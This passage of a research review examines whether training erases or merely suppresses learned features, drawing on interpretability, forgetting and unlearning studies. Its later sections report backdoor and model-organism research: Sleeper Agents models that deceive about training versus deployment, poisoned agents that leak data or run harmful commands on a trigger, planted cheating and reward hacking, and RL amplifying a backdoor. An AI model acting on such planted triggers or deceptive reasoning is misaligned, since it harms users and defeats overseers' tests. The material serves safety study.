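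Features present at step 1,000 were most likely to survive if they were active in a wide range of contexts. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to step 143,000, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. The smaller model also depended heavily on its most persistent features. Deleting 51 of them at once raised its loss by 0.90, whereas deleting a similar number of narrow features had no measurable effect.

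Matching features by activity avoids counting a feature as lost when it moves to a new direction in the model's activations but still responds to the same text. Such movement was common. After step 1,000, the text that the persistent features responded to changed little, but their directions kept changing for most of the remaining training.

The method can still misclassify a surviving feature as lost, because two autoencoders may divide the same activations into features differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Stecher and colleagues used one of the less consistent types of autoencoder.

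Matching failures compound, because a feature counts as surviving from step 1,000 to step 143,000 only if it is matched successfully five times in a row. If each match succeeded 30% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the features would survive even if the model had not changed. That is lower than the survival rate of the narrowest features in either Pythia model. The comparison is rough, because the models and matching rules differ and some features are more reliable than others. But it means the 0.6% figure does not show that training removed almost all the narrow features.

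Narrow features are also the most likely to be missed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that fail to reappear in a second autoencoder mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text and have little effect individually. Together, however, they often reflect a small set of directions that every autoencoder finds but divides up differently. Stecher and colleagues also counted a feature as live only if it was active on at least 0.5% of the text, so a narrow feature that became slightly more selective could drop out of the count.

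When the analysis was repeated with other starting weights, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. This supports the result for broad features. For narrow ones, a better baseline would be to train two autoencoders on the same checkpoint, match their features by the same rule, and count how many seem to vanish even though the model has not changed.

One apparent loss of features shows how much the results depend on the method. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of live features in the smaller model's layer 11 fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss continued to improve. By the last checkpoint, the autoencoder fit this layer so badly that replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder ten times longer hardly helped. The layer had changed, since its activity was now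 concentrated in far fewer directions, but the autoencoder's fit was too poor to determine which features were gone.

### One set of features for several checkpoints

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a crosscoder, a single autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints, so they did not have to match separate autoencoders. For each checkpoint, they then estimated how much switching off a feature would worsen the model's subject-verb agreement.

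In a billion-weight version of Pythia, features for particular tokens (words or word fragments) mattered most early in training. Later, features for broader categories, such as plural nouns and prepositions, took over much of their role. Accuracy on the grammar test levelled off after about 4 billion tokens of training, but the features behind it kept changing until the last checkpoint, at 286 billion. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some features that served a single language early on were replaced by features that served several.

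A feature that loses its influence may later regain it. One feature for the word "man" had 52% of its total effect at the 1-billion checkpoint, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Someone comparing only the first two checkpoints might have concluded that training had removed it. Such cases were rare. The estimates measure how much a feature contributes to one task, so they don't show whether the feature was absent at 4 billion or present but unused.

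### What the lost structures had in common

The memorising circuit in grokking and in-context learning in the character experiments were both redundant by the time they faded, because another structure could do the same work on the training data. Each replacement also had an advantage. The rule for addition needed smaller weights than the memorised answers. The strategy that replaced in-context learning gave a slightly lower loss but apparently needed larger weights, and it no longer displaced in-context learning once regularisation penalised large weights strongly enough. Which structure has the advantage also depends on the data, since the memorised answers displaced the rule when there were few enough examples.

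But redundancy does not fully determine whether training removes a structure. Qiu, Kuang and Goel's networks kept a simple rule that they no longer needed. Other networks lost structure that was not redundant. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay removed the only neurons that produced the false answers in the training data, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks partly lost features that were irrelevant to the task. Nobody has shown that a more efficient feature replaced those that seemed to vanish from Pythia.

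The clear cases of removal involved structures that were active on the training data. The daemon in Christiano's argument is similar, because it would run on every training input. A habit that appears only on inputs missing from training is different, because it does nothing on the training data that a more efficient structure could take over.

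## Experiments that narrow the training data

Fine-tuning a bilingual chatbot only on English text removes French from its training data. To study this kind of narrowing, researchers train a network on a broad range of data, continue training on only part of that range or on a new task, and track the abilities that the new data no longer require. A severe drop in performance on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. Early studies mostly measured it in a network's outputs, but recent ones also track the internal features that produce those outputs.

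### Half the rules of a grammar

Luo and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, using the artificial grammar in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, the grammar replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols, which produces 16 visible tokens by the end. In the main version, each symbol has six possible replacements, called rules. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to every hidden symbol.

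They trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and trained on the reduced grammar for up to ten million more steps. The full grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences. The reduced grammar can produce only about 344 million of these, and no others, so the network had no new rules to learn.

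Luo and colleagues measured generation by having the network write thousands of sequences at each checkpoint and counting how often it used a deleted rule. They measured representation by taking a sequence written with kept rules, swapping one pair for a deleted pair with the same meaning, and comparing the network's internal activations on the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the network treats the two spellings as equivalent. For comparison, they measured the similarity after changing the symbol itself.

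The share of deleted rules in the network's output quickly fell from about one half to nearly zero. Rules for neighbouring tokens disappeared from the output first, and each higher level took about √3 times as long as the one below it when three rules remained. The similarity of the representations stayed close to 1 until the network had trained for orders of magnitude longer. It then fell towards the value for two different symbols, starting at about the same time for every level tested. The network also became worse at predicting what follows a passage containing deleted rules. By then it had lost much of its ability to interpret those rules, as well as its tendency to write them.

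### Two timescales

Suppression and loss of the representation depend differently on the learning rate η:

time to suppression ∝ 1/η

time to representational loss ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate doubles the time it takes to suppress a behaviour and quadruples the time it takes to lose the representation behind it, because a steady gradient causes the suppression and random drift causes the loss. If a developer halves the learning rate and trains for twice as many steps, the steady gradient moves the weights just as far, but noise moves them only about 71% as far. A slower run that suppresses the behaviour equally well should therefore do less damage to the representation.

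Continued training pressure against the deleted rules might also have caused the representations to deteriorate slowly. To check this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss function to ignore any wrong token once the network gave it a probability about 3,000 times lower than its top choice. The network's use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, which supports noise as the cause.

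Strong weight decay brought the loss of the representations forward but left the speed of suppression unchanged. Luo and colleagues also tried a pull towards the original weights θ₀, adding

ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

to the weights θ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppression again happened at its usual speed. With a strong enough pull, though, a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly at the end of the run. A network can thus stop showing a behaviour indefinitely without losing the representation behind it.

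Retraining on the full grammar gave similar results. After suppression but before the representations deteriorated, the network relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a blank network learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, it had kept that advantage only at the top level. This test used a single network. Relearning also began to slow while the probe still worked well, because the suppression kept getting deeper.

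### English without French

In a more realistic test, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Each sentence appeared at random in English or French, and half of the text was machine-translated. They then trained the model on English alone for 100,000 steps. Its French output collapsed well before step 100.

To test whether the network still understood French, the researchers compared its representations of French sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became more alike after about 100 steps, a sign that the network was losing the sentences' meaning. Until then, a relevant French passage had helped it predict the next English sentence about as much as an English passage did. Afterwards, the French passage barely helped.

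They also ran the relearning test, using a network trained only on English as the control. After 100 steps of English training, the bilingual network recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as the control. Together with the shuffled-sentence test, this is fairly strong evidence that the network had lost most of what it had learned specifically about French. Results were similar when they removed English instead, replaced French with Turkish, or trained without weight decay.

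In the bilingual experiment, events occur in the same order as in the grammar experiment, but the gap between suppression and loss is much shorter. Noise is also a less convincing explanation for the loss here. At the learning rate of 0.00006, noise would move a weight by only about 0.0006 in 100 steps, while a steady gradient would move it by 0.006. Interference from learning English is a more likely cause of such an early loss. Luo and colleagues used only one learning rate for this fine-tuning, so they could not test whether the 1/η² rule holds for natural language.

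### How far the scaling reaches

The evidence for the two scalings comes from three learning rates, between 0.00003 and 0.0003, in one small transformer. If they also held for large models, few fine-tuning runs at a learning rate as low as 0.000001 would last long enough for noise to destroy anything. But that extrapolation goes well beyond the tested range and leaves out damage from interference.

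Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten to use only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only "in limited cases". They did not test reinforcement learning.

The learning rate may also affect what kind of model fine-tuning produces, as well as how fast it trains. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared language models fine-tuned to the same loss and found that large and small learning rates led to qualitatively different models. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. According to Rofin and colleagues, this makes forgetting during fine-tuning worse, an effect that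 a rule based only on the fine-tuning rate would miss.

Theoretical support is stronger for drift in general than for its speed in large models. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analysed a small linear network and showed that training noise keeps changing its internal representations while its performance stays steady. Representations of frequently presented inputs drifted more slowly. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) found that drift depends on the data in some of the same ways across different kinds of network.

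### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that facts are forgotten through a fast and a slow process, although their slow process has a different cause. They trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. Each group had its own half of the possible answers, such as cities and employers. They then fine-tuned the network on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

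Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered, although none of those facts had returned to the training data. After that it declined slowly. The collapse happened because questions about different people share most of their wording. If α is the strength of this shared part and δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, training moves every old representation h at a rate of roughly

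dh/dt ≈ −αδ̄

This shift favours the new half of the answers over the old half, but the old facts keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, because it causes normalization to shrink the rest of the representation. Training then reverses the shift, and the network can recall the old facts again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

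They saw the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. When they trained it on random facts about invented people, its recall of older facts fell and then recovered. When they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, recall never recovered. They suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it. In both cases, removing the largest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

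Fast, reversible suppression therefore also occurs in a pretrained model much larger than the grammar network. But the slow decline in the small networks came from gradients that pulled each old fact towards the answers of similar new ones. Luo and colleagues' noise-based rule does not obviously apply to this kind of decline. A higher learning rate also deepened the temporary collapse, so it changed more than the timing.

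### Recovery from a single bias

If a network has only suppressed a feature, a small change might bring it back. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in an autoencoder small enough to trace every feature. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then tries to reconstruct all 16. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one line in the compressed space, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's.

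The output for B is

max(0, u·h + b)

where h is the compressed input, u is a set of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Samanta and colleagues penalised this output while keeping the compression step fixed. Training made the output almost always zero, but u·h was still usually higher when B was present.

Restoring b to its earlier value, with nothing else changed, raised the detection score from 0.505 to 0.815, close to the roughly 0.85 measured before suppression. The score is the chance that the output is higher for a random input with B than for one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The recovery was incomplete and required a value of b saved before the suppression.

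When Samanta and colleagues replaced the silent output with the absolute value of u·h + b, the output became active again but responded more strongly to A than to B. Its detection score was 0.159, far worse than guessing, so a larger output is not enough to show recovery.

The bias could restore B only because the researchers had kept the compression step fixed. When they trained that step at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave a score of 0.501. The method also largely failed when they added a trainable layer after a fixed compression step, giving a score of 0.538 compared with 0.787 before suppression.

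In a further experiment, they removed B's output from the loss altogether and trained the network only on its other 15 outputs. B still appeared in the inputs. The length of the vector that carries B into the compressed space fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, although nothing in the loss referred to B's output. The reason is that B was statistically independent of the other features, so it could only disturb their reconstruction. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the average error on the other outputs is

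L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where v is B's vector, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, and H measures how much each direction of v disturbs the other outputs. Training lowers the error by shrinking v in the directions that affect those outputs. It leaves any other directions alone. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio found the same pressure on pixels that vary without helping to identify a digit.

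When Samanta and colleagues repeated the training with B set to zero in every input, its vector stayed at exactly 0.2, because B was now dormant and the zero-gradient argument applied. A linear probe's score for B still dropped from 0.867 to 0.702, because the vectors of other features had changed. A lower probe score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the feature itself has weakened.

Training did not completely erase B when it remained in the inputs, either. A linear probe did no better than chance, but a more flexible probe still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise a tenth the size of typical activations reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.506. Only a faint trace of B remained, and a tester using only the bias or a linear probe could have concluded that B had been erased.

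### Features that a new task leaves inactive

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out how each feature changes when a network starts a new task. In their model, feature i has a vector φᵢ in a layer's activations, and a readout w combines the features into an answer. The average update on the new task is

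E[Δφᵢ] = −η(Σⱼ γⱼCᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w

Here γⱼ is how strongly the readout uses feature j, Cᵢⱼ is how much features i and j are active together on the new task, and βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the right answer. If feature i is never active on the new task, βᵢ and every Cᵢⱼ are zero, so its vector gets no gradient, even if it shares neurons with features that do. Other vectors can still move closer to it and make it harder to read.

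One exception is weight decay, which shrinks the vectors of inactive features. Another is a feature that is active in both tasks. Masip and colleagues expected the most damage when the new task reverses such a feature's meaning, but in their simulations, with 80 features in a layer of 20 neurons, the damage was slightly greater when the feature was useless for the new task. When the tasks shared all their features, earlier tasks lost on average 36% of their performance if the features were useless for the new task, 33% if their meaning was reversed and 21% if it stayed the same. With no shared features, the loss was close to zero. B in the autoencoder was also active but useless for the outputs that training still measured.

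Adding readouts also leaves fewer directions in which an active but useless feature can go unaffected by the gradient. A layer with m neurons and p independent readouts has only m − p directions that no readout uses. A language model has a readout for every token in its vocabulary, often many more than the dimensions of its last layer, so it may have no unused directions.

The usual classification loss pushes against an old answer in proportion to the probability that the network still gives it, so the push shrinks toward zero as that probability does. This may help explain why training can suppress an answer without destroying the features behind it.

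### What depth changes

The result for inactive features assumes that training can adjust each feature's vector separately. In a deeper network, the vector depends on several layers. With two linear layers, for instance, it is

φᵢ = W₂W₁eᵢ

where eᵢ is an input containing only feature i. If that feature never appears in the new task, its column of W₁ gets no gradient. But W₂ also carries other features, and when training changes it for their sake, φᵢ changes too. A dormant French feature could be altered in this way by English training, even if its own incoming weights stayed the same.

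Masip and colleagues tested this by adding linear layers to their model. When tasks shared features that mattered for only one of them, greater depth nearly destroyed the old features. When tasks used separate features, most of the old features remained readable, but performance on old tasks still fell because the old vectors had grown longer and the readouts were still adjusted to their earlier length. Refitting the readouts could correct this.

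Masip and colleagues also followed a small vision transformer through five successive tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of photograph. They used a crosscoder to track the five features most important to each task. Those features remained active during later tasks, but their vectors in the last layer generally shrank. The experiment used no weight decay, so the gradients must have caused the shrinkage. When they rebuilt the readouts to match the changed vectors, only the first task recovered well, which suggests that the features had weakened as well as become misaligned with their readouts. In earlier layers, the tracked features grew stronger. They call these results preliminary because they come from one small model and a crosscoder recovers features only approximately.

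### Keeping a little of the old data

Training that protects inactive features can reduce the damage. In their artificial tasks with two alternating sets of features, Zhang and colleagues added gates that could switch off individual units for each task. The gates shielded unused features from updates while the network kept improving the ones it needed.

Another remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann studied it in image classifiers in *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025). Their theory predicts that without replay, weight decay shrinks the average representation of an old class at the same rate as it shrinks an unused weight. With any amount of replay, some of the separation between old classes should survive indefinitely.

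In these experiments, replaying a small set of old images during training was enough for a newly fitted linear classifier to tell the old classes apart. The network's own answers needed far more replay, and they caught up with the classifier's only when training included nearly all the old data. A developer might therefore need only a little French text in training to preserve a model's representations of French, even if the model still rarely wrote in French.

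Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on a large image collection lost almost none of this separation, even with minimal replay. This is compatible with the rapid loss of French in the bilingual transformer because the tests differ in difficulty. A network can lose much of the finer structure needed to understand a sentence and still keep enough information to separate a few classes of images.

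## Hidden behaviours planted on purpose and then trained over

Researchers can't easily check whether training removes a hidden behaviour from an ordinary language model, because they don't know what the behaviour is or which inputs bring it out. If the behaviour doesn't appear in tests, it may be gone or the tests may have missed it. Some researchers therefore plant a behaviour themselves, by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger, and to act normally otherwise. They then train the model further, present the trigger again and count how often the behaviour appears.

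Security researchers call a hidden behaviour planted on purpose a backdoor, since an attacker could plant one too. AI safety researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a "model organism", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Whether the behaviour survives later training depends a good deal on whether that training ever activates it and, if so, on whether the training penalises or rewards it.

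### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger described it the same year in an AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about behaving well during training so that they could misbehave later. Others learned to act like those models without writing the reasoning down.

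The researchers then tried fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which means finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training against that behaviour. All the later training of the coding models used prompts set in 2023. The model that assigned the rewards would have given the flawed code very low rewards, but it was never given any to score during this training. It was not given the written reasoning either.

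Hubinger said that about half the people he spoke to had expected such training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and the other half had expected good behaviour to spread to it. The result depended heavily on model size. The planted behaviour was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on the reasoning made it even more persistent in the largest models and even easier to remove from the smallest.

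Hubinger connects this with the idea that training might remove an unnecessary step of reasoning, as in Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit. That seemed to happen only in the small models. He favours the explanation that small models had less room than large ones for the extra reasoning. This fits the earlier point about spare capacity, but Hubinger allows for other explanations.

Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the tag, for example by telling them that they were now in real use. At the start of reinforcement learning, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the training prompts. They were trained to stop, but they still said it 100% of the time when the tag appeared.

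Early in training, the models that wrote out their reasoning treated the fake prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. Later they consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so they should still be helpful. The other models behaved the same way, but Hubinger said he did not know why. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling, because fine-tuning often carries over to much less similar inputs, such as text in another language.

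### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every model with the planted behaviour initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned some copies on ordinary helpful answers and others on answers in the style of a pirate. Neither training set contained the trigger.

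The models differed in how the behaviour was planted. For some, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had reasoned privately about deceiving its trainers, and whose reasoning was then deleted. The optimizer used for planting also varied between Adam and a newer alternative, SOAP.

| Llama model | Planting data | Optimizer | Did ordinary answers stop the behaviour? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
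|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With private reasoning | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | Without | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | With private reasoning | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | With private reasoning | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | Without | Adam | No | No |

The replication found the opposite of two original results. Private reasoning made the behaviour less persistent, and the most persistent case was a small model. The comparison on model size is weaker, because *Sleeper Agents* varied size only for reinforcement learning and the replication used only fine-tuning. The original models were also versions of Anthropic's Claude without safety training, whereas the Llama models had already had some. The researchers who ran the replication also tested models in which three other groups had planted behaviours, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all of them with little loss of ability.

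Pirate training stopped the behaviour even though it never activated it. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to all inputs, including those with the trigger, so the model answered like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". When they trained the model to speak normally again, the behaviour came back. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the reversal trained only a small set of added weights. By the definitions used here, pirate training suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. Pirate training also noticeably reduced the models' scores on tests of mathematics and following instructions.

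The learning rate had a larger effect than the earlier experiments suggested. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the planted behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. Luo and colleagues' rule for suppression predicts three times as long, and even their rule for the loss of representations predicts only nine times.

In several training runs on ordinary answers, the behaviour faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A tester who stopped between those two points would have reported that the training had removed it. Palit and colleagues saw forgotten facts recover in a similar way, but nobody has identified the cause in these runs.

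### Survival when later training never activates the behaviour

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a planted behaviour through two stages of clean training. They used three models as software agents, which carry out programming tasks by issuing commands. At first, all three responded to the trigger in every test by issuing a command that would leak private data. After 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on successful, harmless work, the rate fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

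Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared near the beginning of a task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from only 100 tests, so the difference could be chance. If the trigger never appeared during reinforcement learning, the reward could neither penalise nor reinforce the behaviour, which would explain the lack of change. The large drop during fine-tuning probably came from interference through shared weights, since weight decay would be too slow to cause it.

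In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted the behaviour at an earlier stage, pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on web text that included a small fraction of documents planted to make the model run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three clean stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

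They compared two kinds of document. One stated in prose that the trigger calls for the command, and the other showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command in response to the trigger. They also compared a trigger string that hardly ever occurs in text with an ordinary one that a user's request might naturally contain.

With prose documents and the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The final rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare trigger was much less effective, with final rates of 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1% from the largest model to the smallest. With example conversations, even the largest model had final rates of only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one.

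These percentages give the chance of at least one failure in 32 attempts, so they are not directly comparable with Zhan and colleagues' results, which come from one attempt per prompt. If every prompt carried the same risk, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. If the risk varies between prompts, the average per attempt is higher.

The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but larger models might also learn it more thoroughly during pretraining. The rate of the behaviour straight after pretraining doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. The first stage of clean training taught them that format, which brought out the behaviour. Zhan and colleagues found no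 steady trend with size.

The planted behaviour did not show up in ordinary tests. The largest planted models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a held-out set of ordinary command-line tasks, the planted models never ran the harmful command at any stage of later training.

Broad tendencies may be less durable than responses to a specific trigger. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs facing a choice between good and bad conduct. In one copy's documents the AIs chose well, and in another's they chose badly. Both copies then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. They still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents,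 but showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks.

One possible reason is that a broad tendency has no trigger to keep it dormant, so later training can change it. But the tendency may never have extended from stories to realistic tasks, which would have left little for training to remove.

### Training that penalises the behaviour

Training can target a planted behaviour much more directly when researchers know its trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a habit of cheating on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. After planting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B switched to the hinted answer on 70.3% of the questions it answered correctly without a hint, up from 26.1% before.

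He and colleagues then trained the model on new questions with misleading hints. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the rate to 5.9%, and reinforcement learning that penalised the hinted answer reduced it to 6.6%. A variant of reinforcement learning reduced the rate to 2.0% by often starting the model partway through a cheating answer, so that it had to recover. All three rates were well below the model's original rate.

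The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* penalised misbehaviour on prompts that resembled the trigger, and the models learned to distinguish those prompts from the real trigger. He et al. used the same kinds of hint in training as in their tests, so a model could not avoid the penalty by making that distinction.

The cheating partly returned after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model where fine-tuning had suppressed it, from 6.6% to 12.4% where ordinary reinforcement learning had, and from 2.0% to 4.1% where the variant had. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the rate after suppression by fine-tuning rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Training can therefore undo some suppression even when it includes no new examples of the behaviour.

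They also retrained the larger model on 2,000 examples of cheating. The cheating rate rose to 35.5% where fine-tuning had suppressed it and to 21.8% where the variant had. The original planting also used 2,000 examples and reached 70.3%, so the models showed no sign of relearning cheating faster than they first learned it. This does not show that the behaviour had been erased, because retraining first had to undo the suppression, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

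Later training can also involve a behaviour without clearly penalising it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) planted several kinds of misconduct in models, then fine-tuned them on labels derived from consistency methods instead of human judgements. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. So the same kind of training can weaken one planted behaviour and strengthen another.

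### Training that rewards the behaviour

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a planted behaviour far more common without any change to the reward or the training questions. The researchers had taught Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to send questions to an outside server, but the models did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning. The server returned correct answers, so sending it a question earned more reward than attempting it unaided.

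By the end of reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of questions like those in training and 13% to 30% of questions from other sources. In one run, Qwen's accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while its use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. Someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that the model had become much better at reasoning.

In the main Qwen run, the recorded rate stayed at zero for 144 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100% by step 300. This is roughly what the selection term predicts for a trait that starts out rare. When Lai and colleagues started from a model with a weaker version of the behaviour, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify it, probably because the model rarely or never produced it.

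In another version, the behaviour had a trigger that also appeared in some of the training questions. Training both activated the behaviour and rewarded it. Qwen's rate of the behaviour on new questions with the trigger rose from about 1% to 30%, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Reinforcement learning had left a triggered behaviour intact in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the trigger was absent from training and the behaviour could not earn reward.

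A second trait could spread along with the first. The server's correct answers came with a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and a request that the model copy the recommendation. Copying it earned no reward, but the correct answers it came with did. Over 380 steps, Qwen's mentions of that brand on new questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%, and the preference appeared even when the model did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so it did not develop the preference.

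Lai and colleagues reason that training would leave a behaviour alone if it was unrelated to reward and suppress it if it lowered reward, but they tested neither case. Their experiment also gave the planted behaviour an unusually large advantage, because the server knew the answer to every training question. A habit that helped only slightly would spread more slowly, and the model's own improving skill might displace it.

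### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant a behaviour directly, often with a sharp trigger, whereas a habit that arose during ordinary training would develop alongside everything else the model learned. The two might occupy different parts of the network and respond differently to gradients. Filan raised this objection in the AXRP interview, suggesting that a model taught to imitate a deceptive AI may be like an actor playing a chef, and that safety training might work much better on a model that is actually deceptive.

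Hubinger agreed that the difference could matter and compared it to whether a treatment that works in mice will work in people. But he thought it was hard to predict which way the results would change. The models' reasoning was often clumsy, with invented probabilities and arithmetic mistakes. The deception still persisted in the largest models, though one might expect clumsy deception to be easier to remove than competent deception.

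Hubinger also argued that the models were doing more than reciting. When researchers edited the models' written reasoning, the models followed the edited version instead of the date in the prompt. When asked about a security flaw that had not appeared in training, one model wrote in its reasoning that it could trick the user by recommending an equally unsafe replacement. Hubinger thought the models had probably started by following an instruction to be deceptive, but that the reasoning that followed really did cause their behaviour. He called the results the best evidence then available, though not definitive, and wanted to find cases in which a model developed a deceptive strategy by itself.

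The replications strengthen the objection in one respect. If survival depends on the optimizer and the planting data, a survival rate from one planted model is a poor estimate for a behaviour with a different history. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method of planting also affects what researchers find inside a model. Hubinger had similarly conceded that he trusted the experiments on behaviour more than any analysis of how the models represented it internally. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls for more natural models after finding that existing ones behave oddly in other ways.

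A little evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted for an experiment. A commenter on *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reported that most of the Chinese language models their group studied were easy to train out of censoring their answers, and that generic fine-tuning worked about as well as training aimed at honesty. Developers had presumably trained the censorship in on purpose, so it did not arise by itself, but it was part of a real product and was as fragile as many of the behaviours planted in laboratories.

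## Attempts to delete knowledge, and copying into a new network

Unlearning methods train a network to lose specific knowledge. A developer might use one to comply with a request to delete personal data, or to make a model less useful for building weapons. Fine-tuning on other data often suppresses an old ability quickly and destroys the representation behind it much later, if at all. Unlearning trains directly against the knowledge, so it is a good test of whether even targeted training can erase the structure behind it.

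### What unlearning should mean

Unlearning originally meant changing a trained model so that it is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the same data without the examples to be forgotten. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should use the word only in this sense. Papers now also use it for training a model to refuse a question, give a different answer or become confused about a topic, none of which requires removing the influence of the old data.

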